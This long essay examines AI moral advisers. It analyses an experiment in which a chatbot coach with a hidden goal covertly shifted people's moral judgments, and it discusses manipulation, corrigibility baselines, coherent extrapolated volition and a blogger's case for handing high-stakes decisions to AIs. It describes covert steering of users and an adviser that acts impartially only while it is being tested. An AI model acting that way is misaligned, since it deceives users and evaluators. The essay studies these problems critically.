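The coach tried to lower people's ratings if they were above 5 and raise them if they were below 5. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was instructed to use questions and comparisons, bringing up matters such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives to make people stricter, or motives and pressure to make them more lenient. A sincere Socratic adviser might ask any of the same questions, but it would presumably ask both kinds.

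| Average rating of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Coach pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chat about an unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the intended direction in both cases. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The coach hadn't targeted opinions about how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved, and these shifted much less consistently.

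Participants found the coach and the other chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers conclude from this that people didn't notice the influence. This is only indirect evidence, because someone can like a chatbot and still suspect that it is meant to change their mind.

A more serious problem is regression to the mean. If someone who would usually give a case a 6 happens to give it an 8, their next rating will probably be lower, whatever anyone says to them in between. The coach used the first rating to decide which way to push, so it pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and some of them would have moved that way anyway. The bottom row of the table mixes high and low ratings, so their drifts would largely cancel out.

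The overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw, which is that random drift towards the middle of the scale could make the coach look persuasive. A fall from 8 to 7 counted as positive after a talk with the coach, because the coach had been trying to lower the number, but as negative after a chat about cats and dogs.

In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues check for regression to the mean by comparing the coached ratings with uncoached ratings that started on the same side of 5. Just after the conversations, the coached ratings had moved significantly more in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness). Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain all of the immediate effect, though the p-value for leniency is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

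The evidence that the persuasion lasted two weeks is much weaker. Coached ratings held steady over that period, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that it did last. But high ratings fell significantly over the same two weeks even when the coach had never discussed the case. If coached ratings fell early and uncoached ones fell later, both may have ended up in much the same place. Teng and colleagues don't report how the total change from first rating to last compares between the two, which would show whether this happened.

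The supplementary analysis also can't show that the hidden goal caused the change in people's judgments. Nobody discussed the cases with an honest adviser, and the coach nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Five minutes of balanced discussion about the manager and her relative might also have made extreme opinions more moderate. The experiment is decent evidence that talking to a chatbot about a case can quickly change how people judge it, but only weak evidence that the chatbot's hidden goal determined where their judgments ended up.

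### Persuasion and company rules

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can persuade people. In conversation, AI was more persuasive than the most expert, best prepared and most strongly motivated people the researchers could recruit. Training the humans didn't seem to close the gap. The researchers say, in a passage quoted in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), that what matters now is how, where and on whose behalf people use this ability. An AI adviser designed to get Anna to give a tenth of her income to charity could probably make a better case than any collector who has come to her door.

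An adviser that hides its goal could probably achieve more if the disputed question comes up often. A chatbot that people use for recipes and emails might covertly favour one side on economic policy, but it would seldom get the chance to argue for that side.

A moral adviser would have this chance all the time. Anna would go to it to discuss what she owes to strangers, so the whole conversation would be about the disputed question, and the adviser could still hide its goal. Teng and colleagues studied this combination and found an immediate effect, but people probably change their minds more easily about an imaginary manager than about a tenth of their income.

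Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules against this sort of steering. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models told Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It also suggested that if Claude was influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something had probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told the company's models never to pursue their own agenda by steering users, and counted selective emphasis as steering.

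These are sensible rules for a moral adviser, and a coach with secret instructions to lower people's ratings would violate the intent of both. But they describe how the companies want their models to behave and aren't evidence that the models do. They also don't bind anyone else, including ByteDance, whose model Teng and colleagues used to build their coach.

### Testing an adviser from outside

*AI as IA* notes that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards whatever suits the company or its business partners. It suggests certifying advisers and requiring them to give a detailed justification for every recommendation. This would help with advisers that make recommendations, but a Socratic adviser doesn't make any, and justifying each question it asked wouldn't reveal the questions it left out.

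An outsider could start by testing how much an adviser can steer people. They would make three versions of the same adviser, with secret instructions to lead people towards giving, to lead them away from giving, or only to help them think. They would assign people to the versions at random, whatever their initial views, so that each version sometimes had to push people away from the middle of the scale as well as towards it. Everyone would discuss the same question for the same length of time. This would avoid the main weaknesses of the Hong Kong experiment, because regression to the mean and the effects of ordinary reflection would be the same in all three groups.

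Suppose that, a month later, 60% of those who used the version favouring giving think they owe strangers something, compared with 50% for the version without a goal and 40% for the version against giving. The 20-point gap between the versions for and against giving shows how much the hidden goal can change people's views. The outsider could also give the transcripts to readers who don't know which version produced them. If the readers can tell the versions apart, they could look for the same signs in advisers already on the market. If they can't, reading transcripts won't protect users, and the outsider can detect steering only by comparing outcomes.

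Users of an honest adviser might also end up giving more, because they had noticed a contradiction or learned a fact, so outcomes alone don't show whether an adviser is steering people. The outsider should also check whether a commercial adviser treats opposite views alike. One test user could say that she owes strangers nothing, and another that she owes them half her income, with equally good or bad arguments. An adviser that asks the first user ten hard questions and congratulates the second favours the second view, even if nobody intended it to. This is a practical version of asking whether an opponent would have done the same, and it is easier with software than with people, because anyone with access to an adviser can rerun a conversation with the user's opinions reversed.

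The method could miss an adviser that recognised the test and behaved impartially until it was over, or one that adapted to each user and steered Anna in ways it never steered the test users. Comparing averages could also miss steering that pushed some people towards giving and others away from it.

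## When the enhancer can foresee every verdict

Even a superintelligence that had no hidden goal and never lied might know before the first lesson what each pupil would conclude.

### Three courses

In an invented example, a benevolent superintelligence has designed three courses for a town of 1,000 adults, each with a hundred hours of training in attention, empathy, reasoning and self-control. The family course applies these abilities to dealings with parents, children and neighbours, the workplace course to dealings with colleagues and customers, and the news course to reports from abroad. Each course improves the four abilities as much as the others do, and none includes an argument about what people owe each other. The AI also predicts how many people will, five years from now, accept the duty to distant strangers that Anna denies.

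| Course | People who will accept the duty | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | Rejects it |
| Family | 350 | Rejects it |
| Workplace | 500 | Rejects it |
| News | 650 | Accepts it |

A human teacher who picked the news course would only be picking reading material. When the AI picks it, it knows that 300 more people, including Anna, will accept the duty than if it had picked the family course. Running no course doesn't avoid the problem, because the AI foresees that result too, and no one's abilities improve.

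The predictions needn't be perfect for this to matter. Anna might drop out, or fall in love with an aid worker, and the prediction about her could turn out wrong. But an AI that was often wrong about individuals could still be nearly right about the total, much as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn.

### Choosing without looking at the verdict

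The AI could rank the courses by how much they improve people's abilities. People on both sides of Anna's dispute could agree to this, and nobody's verdict enters the calculation. Here, though, the courses tie. Exact ties would be rare, but near-ties would be common, and small decisions about measurement would settle them. Suppose the news course raised empathy by 12 points and reasoning by 8, while the family course did the reverse. Whoever decided that empathy counts slightly more than reasoning would have chosen the news course. A human council could set the weights innocently because it wouldn't know what followed from them, but if it asked the AI for advice, the AI would know what each choice of weights would lead to.

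Drawing lots would break a tie without favouring anyone. A single draw for the whole town gives an expected total of 500, though the actual total will be 350, 500 or 650. If the AI draws separately for each person, the total will almost certainly fall between 450 and 550, so the AI can again foresee roughly what the town will think, but not what Anna will. Either way, the draw is fair only if the list of options is fair. If the AI adds two more courses that would each lead to 650, the expected total rises to 560.

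Another option is to hide the predicted verdicts from the part of the AI that chooses a course, as orchestras hide players behind a screen at auditions. A separate part would work out how much each course improves people's abilities and pass on only those scores. This is better than a lottery when some courses are better than others. But someone has to decide what else may pass the screen. If a course would leave one person in fifty suicidal, that should obviously be passed on. If a course would leave one person in fifty convinced that foreigners deserve to starve, that should probably be passed on too, but it is a moral verdict. The screen can therefore hide most verdicts, but it can't hide all of them unless the town is willing to accept any verdict.

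The AI could instead let people choose among the courses, but it could foresee their choices too, and those choices would depend on how it described the courses. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology to argue that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. For instance, people like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. The AI has to describe the courses somehow, and it knows how each description would divide the town.

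The enhancer might tell Anna what each course would lead her to believe. She would probably refuse the news course, as most people would refuse lessons that were certain to convert them to a religion they think false. Full disclosure therefore tends to protect whatever people already believe.

A foreseeable choice can still be a person's own. A waiter who knows that a regular customer always orders the soup hasn't ordered it for him. The case is different if the waiter also writes the menu, knows that this customer always takes the second item, and lists the soup second to get rid of it.

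### Which Anna should decide?

Letting Anna choose gives the decision to Anna as she is now, rather than to the Anna who would be glad to have taken the news course. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A person is in some cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. A function *R*<sub>θ</sub> gives the value that a person in that state places on an event. Since the AI's actions can change θ, the person can judge the same event good in one state and bad in another.

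In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob starts out hating conspiracy theories and would give −100 to being shown one. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives +100 to each theory he is shown after that. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later scores of +100 then outweigh the initial −100. They point out that the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome. If Bob had hated Bach and come to love him, few people would object. So we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the AI has wronged Bob.

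They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement the AI should follow. The table shows how each rule applies to Anna if she dislikes the idea of the news course now but would be glad of it afterwards.

| Whose judgement counts | What happens to Anna |
|---|---|
| Anna at each moment, over the whole period | The AI changes her mind if her later satisfaction outweighs her early annoyance |
| Anna at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The AI can't plan a long campaign but may still use quick tricks |
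| Anna at the end | The AI may do anything to her that she will approve of afterwards |
| Anna today | The AI tends to keep her as she is |
| Anna as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her to become any wiser than that |
| Anna at each moment, provided her views develop as they would have without the AI | The AI does little or nothing |
| One version of Anna that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to say which version |
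| Every possible Anna, each of whom must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | The AI doesn't give her the news course |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule either leads to influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be of much use. Even following Anna's present wishes can backfire. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so an AI that served his original ambition would keep him miserable. They remain cautiously hopeful because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. People do manage this, but mostly without knowing how their help will turn out.

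### What Anna would have become anyway

Several of these rules compare the AI's influence with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The AI could use the same comparison to choose a course, by picking the one that keeps the number of people who accept the duty closest to the 420 who would have accepted it anyway. The family course changes that number by 70 and the workplace course by 80, so the AI would pick the family course.

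But suppose the family course makes 135 people give up the duty and 65 others take it up, while the workplace course makes 80 people take it up and none give it up. The family course changes 200 minds and the workplace course 80, so by that count the workplace course is closer. The rule needs a measure of closeness, and which course people take depends on that measure.

Max Harms, who works on AI that people can safely correct, proposed a similar baseline in 2024 as a stopgap. Byrnes (2026) discusses it in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Harms couldn't define the difference between good counsel and manipulation, so the formula penalised the AI for both. It multiplied the amount of power the AI gives people to get what they want by a number between 0 and 1 for how similar their values stay to what they would otherwise have been. Raising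 people's power by 10 units with a similarity of 0.9 would score 9, so the AI would prefer that to raising it by 16 with a similarity of 0.5, which would score 8. Harms has since abandoned the formula because its measure of power could have rewarded an AI for wrecking the world.

Harms always considered the baseline a bad choice, since it would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, because plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty applies only to changes in what people value for its own sake. The AI can tell someone that the shop is closed, which changes their plans, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them harrowing stories. Byrnes then conceded that the criticism might have been overstated.

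For Anna, this would mean that the AI could tell her that a company she part-owns is draining a village's wells, but couldn't use famine reports to train her empathy. The distinction is real, but it rules out much of what people mean by moral improvement. It is also hard to apply, because a story about pigs may be harrowing even if it contains only facts.

The baseline also includes other influences on Anna, such as advertisers, politicians and other companies' chatbots. An AI that had to leave her values as they would have been without it couldn't protect her from any of them. When a critic raised this, Harms agreed and suggested making the comparison over a very short time, so that Anna could at least ask for protection. But then changes too small to matter on any given day might add up over the years.

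Byrnes considers a more ambitious baseline, what Anna would conclude if she had unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The AI would be counselling her if it moved her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moved her away. Coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal for AI, relies on a similar idealisation. Someone with literally infinite time to think might go mad, and Byrnes isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, or that people would like the result if it had one.

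The three courses suggest another reason for doubt. If a hundred hours on family and a hundred hours on the news lead Anna to different conclusions, her conclusion after unlimited time may depend on where she starts. To avoid relying on a single path, one commenter on Byrnes's post describes consulting all the people Anna might become and acting only if they approve on the whole. In the example, three of the four future Annas reject the duty, so they would presumably vote against the news course. But if the AI could have run five courses about the news, the Annas who took them might outvote the others. As the commenter recognises, the answer depends on how much weight each possible future gets.

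If the AI did know what Anna would ideally conclude, it would have little reason to improve her moral capacities. It could tell her the answer and describe it as her own.

### Foreseeing without intending

Perhaps the AI's aim can be neutral even if it foresees the verdicts, as long as it isn't trying to produce them. A dentist foresees that an injection will hurt but doesn't intend the pain, and one sign of this is that she would be pleased if it didn't hurt. Similarly, an AI that chose the news course only because it improved people's abilities wouldn't mind if 350 people accepted the duty instead of 650.

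This is convincing if the news course is clearly the best one. The dentist can explain why she causes pain, because no painless injection works as well. If she had an equally good painless injection and used the painful one, people would start to wonder whether she intended the pain. Similarly, if three courses are equally good for people's abilities, the AI can't cite those abilities to explain why it picked the news course. It intended the verdicts if it picked the course because of them, but not if it drew lots.

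Foresight causes the most trouble when the options are otherwise equal. Human teachers rarely face this, because they have only a few courses to choose from. A superintelligence could design thousands of courses that improve people's abilities equally well, and by choosing among them it could produce almost any distribution of opinion.

The AI has some responsibility for a verdict even when it doesn't intend it. A factory owner who only wants to make paint is still responsible for the colour his waste turns the river, especially if he knew what colour it would be.

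### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann's research focuses on how values come to change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI is increasingly able to affect them. A series of posts called *The Value Change Problem* sets out the resulting task of making sure that AI neither changes people's values illegitimately nor prevents legitimate changes.

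Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley starts watching videos about jazz because an algorithm keeps recommending them. All three end up with the same taste, so any moral difference must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann's main criterion is self-determination, which depends on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. By this standard, Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

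All three courses could meet this standard if people joined freely, could leave, and had time between lessons to reconsider. The AI therefore can't use it to choose among them, though it would rule out drugging Anna's coffee. The standard is also harder to apply to a superintelligence than to a cult, because the AI could let Anna leave at any time but arrange the lessons so that she never wanted to. Her freedom to leave means little if the AI designed the course to make her stay.

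Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replies to Byrnes with a different test, drawn from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that people should normally trust their own future opinions. Demski suggests that a change of mind is legitimate if the person would defer to the result, as a chess novice would happily copy a grandmaster's move without knowing in advance what it will be. People don't defer to the opinions they expect to hold when drunk, and many refuse heroin even though they know they would want more after taking it.

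This test at least takes foresight into account, because Anna can apply it to a prediction. If she trusts the news course and learns that it will convince her, she has a reason to change her mind straight away. But she may trust the family course just as much, and that course will convince her of the opposite. She can't defer to both future selves, so she would need to know which course left out something important.

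Ammann's other danger, blocking legitimate change, is easy to overlook. A council afraid of influencing anyone might tell the AI to run no courses. Anna would then keep her opinion partly because the council had decided not to let her examine it. Ammann, like Mill, thinks people need room to discover their mistakes.

An AI could also close off that room by accident. Ammann takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen the idea of "value collapse", in which people express a value as a simple measure and gradually stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. Students who chase grades may lose their curiosity. An AI that screened job applications would be very good at finding candidates who met the company's criteria, but it would just as reliably reject the odd applicant who might have shown the company that its criteria were wrong. Similarly, if the town's AI ranks courses by their effect on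 four abilities, people may have less chance to discover that a fifth, such as patience, matters more.

### Counsel or manipulation?

Byrnes doubts that anyone can find a principled boundary between good and bad ways of changing people's values. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People call this manipulation because they trace the action back through Ahmed to what Bob wanted. If nobody had deceived Ahmed, they would stop at Ahmed and say that he pressed the button of his own free will. In Byrnes's view, this treats the will as an uncaused source of action. Real desires always have causes, such as hormones, upbringing and things other people said earlier that day.

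Most people can usually ignore this because they don't know the causes. Byrnes argues that the better an observer can model someone, the less sense it makes to say that the observer is or isn't manipulating them. Someone balancing a pile of rocks can choose not to think about where the rocks will end up, but can't let the rocks express themselves. A superintelligence might see Anna in much the same way. Even among humans, whether people call something manipulation often depends on whether they approve of it. Readers of books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People* don't generally think of themselves as manipulators. An AI could likewise shift a whole society's norms towards its own goal while sincerely calling this counsel.

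This argument seems to go too far. People don't become less free because someone knows them well, and a woman whose husband is certain she will refuse a bribe still deserves credit for refusing it. Some manipulation is also easy to describe without mentioning free will. As one of Byrnes's commenters points out, a speaker can say something false or incomplete, expecting the listener to form a false belief and act on it in the speaker's interest. A superintelligence would be able to tell better than anyone when it was doing that.

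But the three courses contain no lies, and none of them has to leave anyone with a false belief. They differ only in which true things people spend a hundred hours on. Byrnes seems right that the ordinary idea of manipulation gives no clear answer in such cases, and these cases matter most for an enhancer who means well.

Byrnes also considers some technical proposals. One is to penalise an AI for having a large impact, because changing a person's goals has unusually large effects, but good advice has large effects too. Another identifies an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. But a person whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still count as an agent if they then made a brilliant plan to get them. A third is to let the AI learn from people which interactions they consider good. Byrnes worries that an AI with goals of its own could gradually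 change what people consider good.

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks a real boundary probably exists even though nobody has described it. Intelligent planning involves breaking large problems into smaller ones. If the part of a mind working on one small problem could make progress by overwriting the other parts' goals, the mind would never finish anything complicated. Any general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses there is a natural way, though he admits we can't tell from this argument what it is.

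Byrnes replies that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater for a party still has the party in mind, so they don't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth answers that people lose sight of their larger goals all the time. This is true, but it weakens the argument, because it suggests that a mind can work quite well with only partial protection against such interference.

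Even if Wentworth is right, the solution might not help Anna. A part of a mind gets its goal from the whole, so the other parts only have to leave that goal alone. But Anna is still working out what she values. An AI that left her values alone would be following Harms's stopgap, and the problem was how to improve on that stopgap.

### Aiming at understanding

The proposal closest to neutrality of aim is that the AI should give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes finds this attractive but thinks it would make the AI a bad teacher. To explain something new and counterintuitive, a teacher has to notice where the pupil is confused and keep explaining until the pupil understands. That means caring what the pupil believes, and beliefs are hard to separate from desires. Byrnes especially wants future AI to explain the dangers of AI to people, and fears that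 an AI would be useless for this if it didn't care whether people believed it.

This is a good objection to complete indifference, but a teacher can care about some beliefs and not others. A biology teacher may work hard to make her pupils understand evolution, knowing that some will lose their faith, without wanting them to. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a similar AI, which would try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments but not try to affect what they concluded from them.

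In the town, this would require a test of understanding. Each person could state the best case for the duty to strangers and the best case against it, and then find the weakest point in each. People who hold each view would mark the statements of it, without knowing which side the writer was on. Suppose that after the family course, the average person scores 9 out of 10 on the case against the duty and 4 on the case for it. After the news course, the scores are 5 and 9, and after the workplace course they are 7 and 7. If the AI goes by the lower of the two scores, it will choose the workplace course. It can put as much effort as it likes into raising that score, so Byrnes's objection to an uninterested teacher doesn't apply.

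Another advantage of the test is that people can pass it without changing their minds, much as right-wing students could answer as radicals without becoming radicals. Another commenter raises the problem that a sincere conspiracy theorist can be just as eager as a good teacher to clear up people's confusions. The test would help here too, because the conspiracy theorist's pupils would probably do badly when they had to state the case against the conspiracy.

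Someone would still have to decide which sides to include in the test. Anna's view obviously belongs, but it's less obvious whether people should have to make the best case for letting foreigners starve. The churchwarden who values inherited customs might also object that people who can criticise their own view from every angle become less attached to it. Understanding will also change some people's minds, and the AI still foresees that 500 people will accept the duty after the workplace course, compared with 420 if it does nothing.

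The test would not get rid of ties either. A superintelligence could find many courses that produced equally good understanding but different verdicts, and it would have to choose among them at random. By then, though, less would depend on the choice, because everyone would know the arguments that the other courses might have emphasised.

The drawback is that the AI would have to stop once people understood. If a bias led them to dismiss an argument they fully understood, the AI wouldn't look for a way around it. That may be unacceptable when the argument is a warning that could save everyone's life. In Anna's case, the AI might teach her to argue for giving better than most donors could, and then do nothing more if she still kept her money.

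## Alternatives that leave people's minds unaltered

If Anna can argue both sides and still keeps her money, an AI that won't push her further could try to get good results in other ways. It could predict what a wiser Anna would want and act on that, stop people from committing the worst acts, or do the moral thinking itself. It wouldn't have to choose which of her abilities to strengthen, but it might still have to choose moral conclusions.

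### Predicting what wiser people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a superintelligence should do if its programmers don't trust their own moral views enough to build them in. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

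The AI would work out the volition of humanity as a whole, which is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster includes thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after thinking for another week, see a simpler way and prefer it.

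The last of these clauses deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. It predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky adds that the AI should imagine people who "had grown up farther together", because people shape one another's views and nobody matures in isolation.

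The AI would then act only where these predictions converge and people's wishes fit together. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI should also change its method if it predicts that people wouldn't want a certain desire to count, or would prefer another procedure altogether.

Yudkowsky has three terms for what can go wrong with a prediction. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Anna would accept the duty to strangers in half of her possible futures and reject it in the other half. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when she would resent both having given the money and having kept it. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her now. It is short if she would readily agree, medium if she would need a long education first, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible.

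All three should make the AI more reluctant to act, but they weaken the case for granting a predicted request more than the case for heeding a predicted objection. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Preventing one bad outcome rules out far fewer futures than bringing about a particular one. Yudkowsky reconsidered before finishing the essay and decided that the rule belonged in the starting design only if it didn't make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

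He wouldn't let a human friend take such liberties. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend has to accept his decision, because humans predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. But he thinks that building a superintelligence that explains why a wish is disastrous and then grants it anyway would be little better than murder. So the AI might not have to accept Anna's refusal, even though her friends would.

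### Which wiser Anna?

The proposal improves moral capacities only in a model of the person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, lists the improvements as more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. The council could have taught all of these in its hundred hours of lessons. Under the proposal, a simulated Anna reads the famine reports while the real Anna keeps scrolling past them. Somebody still has to decide what the simulated Anna reads and when she has read enough. Arbital concedes that even "know more" seems value-laden, and that extra self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

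Philosophers who define a person's values as what an idealised version of her would want have the same difficulty. Giving her all the facts seems neutral, but it doesn't settle how she should weigh her parents against strangers. If these philosophers also make her calm and imaginative, they have to explain why calm judgements are better than angry ones. They can't reply that calm people are right more often, because on their view the right answer is whatever the idealised person concludes.

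They could ask Anna how she would like to be idealised. She may not know, or her answer may protect a mistake, as when a member of a strict sect asks that her wiser self never read the sect's critics. Asking the wiser Anna is circular, because somebody has to produce her first. Her approval afterwards wouldn't prove much, just as Bob's didn't once he loved conspiracy theories.

These choices matter if different idealisations give different answers, as the three courses did for the real Anna. Even if every simulated Anna eventually read everything, the order might affect what she made of it. Yudkowsky partly recognised this problem. He accepted that the programmers choose the starting definition of volition, and that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each consistent by its own standards. The AI might survey them all to see whether one was obviously best, but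 it would need a standard for judging that.

The rule for combining people's wishes can also have unexpected results. In one proposal, everyone's representatives negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. This gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, but it can also let a small minority take everything from the rest. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else. If the other 99% value a good future at 1 and this hell at −100, failure to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for them. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to harm them. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this flaw and agrees that it rules out the random choice as a starting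 point.

Disagreement between idealisations does less damage if the AI uses them only to rule things out. The possible wiser Annas may disagree about giving a tenth, but hardly any of them would want the human race to die out. Arbital recommends that the AI act where people's wishes agree and leave the rest alone. For example, it should stop people from being killed but not choose their pizza toppings. That seems the most defensible use of the idea, but it offers little help with Anna's question, because the AI would either leave the question alone or follow an idealisation that happened to settle it.

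If the AI found no agreement anywhere, Arbital says, the designers probably idealised people badly and should try again. It also warns against trying a dozen times, because the version that passed would probably be the first one whose flaws were hidden. The designers would be choosing a method by its results, like the enhancer who adjusted process X until it stopped producing abolitionists. Arbital considers the proposal far too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence and recommends giving that system a more limited task.

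### Blocking the worst acts

The God Machine, which Savulescu and Persson describe in a 2012 paper, is much less ambitious. It is a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide on a grossly immoral act such as murder, torture or rape, or has just done so. The person then has a change of heart or forgets the idea. The machine ignores petty theft, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing a greater evil can justify it. So it leaves most people's minds unaltered most of the time, but it does alter the mind of a would-be murderer.

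Persson and Savulescu say that the machine isn't moral enhancement, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do what is right. A cruel man would stay cruel, though he would never torture anyone. Harris accuses them of shifting their position, since in 2008 they wanted moral enhancement powerful enough to ensure that nobody used weapons of mass destruction. His accusation is at most half right. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, lists the 2012 paper among the places where Persson and Savulescu had already denied that the machine was an enhancement. But a machine like this could provide the guarantee they asked for in 2008, which a stronger sense of sympathy never could.

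Harris's main objection is that being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, and the God Machine removes the choice. Persson and Savulescu answer with a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Someone decides to do the right thing for good reasons, unaware that a mechanism in their brain would have changed a wrong decision. The mechanism never operates, so they seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Young points out that people living under the God Machine would know it prevented them from murdering their neighbours, so they could hardly take credit for not doing so.

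Harris also argues that people can lose a freedom without noticing. If the government secretly cancels your passport, you have lost the freedom to travel even if you never try to leave. The passport example is convincing, but it's less clear that anyone is worse off for losing the ability to torture a child. Persson and Savulescu think the value of that freedom is negligible compared with the harm to the victim. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) agrees that defenders of the "freedom to fall" have to explain why it outweighs the value of people behaving morally.

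In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow raises an objection to the God Machine that doesn't depend on the value of being able to do wrong. It comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagines a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could stop him at any time. The God Machine could likewise control any decision. Sparrow concludes that it takes away people's freedom altogether, however rarely it intervenes.

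That may be too strong, since the police could also do far more to people than they normally do. It matters whether the people under such a power can control it. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts the machine blocks. But killing and torturing innocent people without their consent would stay permanently on a blacklist, and certain other acts would stay permanently on a whitelist. If members of the assembly were about to move any of these acts, the machine would intervene to stop them. The assembly would therefore have control only in borderline cases, and the machine would have it in the most important ones. Persson and Savulescu defend this on the grounds that democracies make terrible mistakes, as Germany did in 1933, but whoever writes the lists might make terrible mistakes too.

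The lists consist of moral conclusions. Most people accept the obvious entries, but defining "grossly immoral" is harder. For the sake of argument, Young takes it to mean whatever most members of a society agree is grossly immoral. In Huckleberry Finn's society, that might have included helping a slave to escape.

Even the uncontroversial entries on the black list depend on a view of what Anna owes other people. Designing a machine to stop her from poisoning a village's well but let her ignore a famine assumes that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Anna accepts that principle, but Persson and Savulescu reject it. If they added failing to help to the black list, the machine would make her give. They could reply that enforcing help would restrict freedom too much, but that is also a moral judgement about how much sacrifice other people's lives can justify.

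Harris thinks letting a machine write its own list would be worse than relying on theirs. The machine might reason that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to have neither.

### Letting AI do the moral thinking

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger then visiting the research organisation Forethought, has more confidence in a machine's reasoning. The blogger argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that they should think about ethics and change their priorities when they meet better arguments, not simply apply today's values.

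The case starts from the claim that people could easily miss the right moral answers. Some philosophers think the best population is the one with the most total happiness, even if each life is barely worth living. Others count an extra life as a gain only if it is happy enough. An ideal future on the first view could be actively bad on the second, and specialists still disagree about which is right. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steered by any moral theory would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If so, carrying on as usual would lose more than 99% of the possible value. These guesses rely on the idea that most of that value lies in using distant space to create huge numbers of happy minds.

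Even if an AI found the right answers, people might not believe it, or might agree and do nothing. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, rarely change what they do. Students who took a class on meat ethics did only a little better. People have presumably already corrected the mistakes they minded correcting least, so the advice they most needed might be the advice they were least willing to follow, perhaps about the suffering of wild animals.

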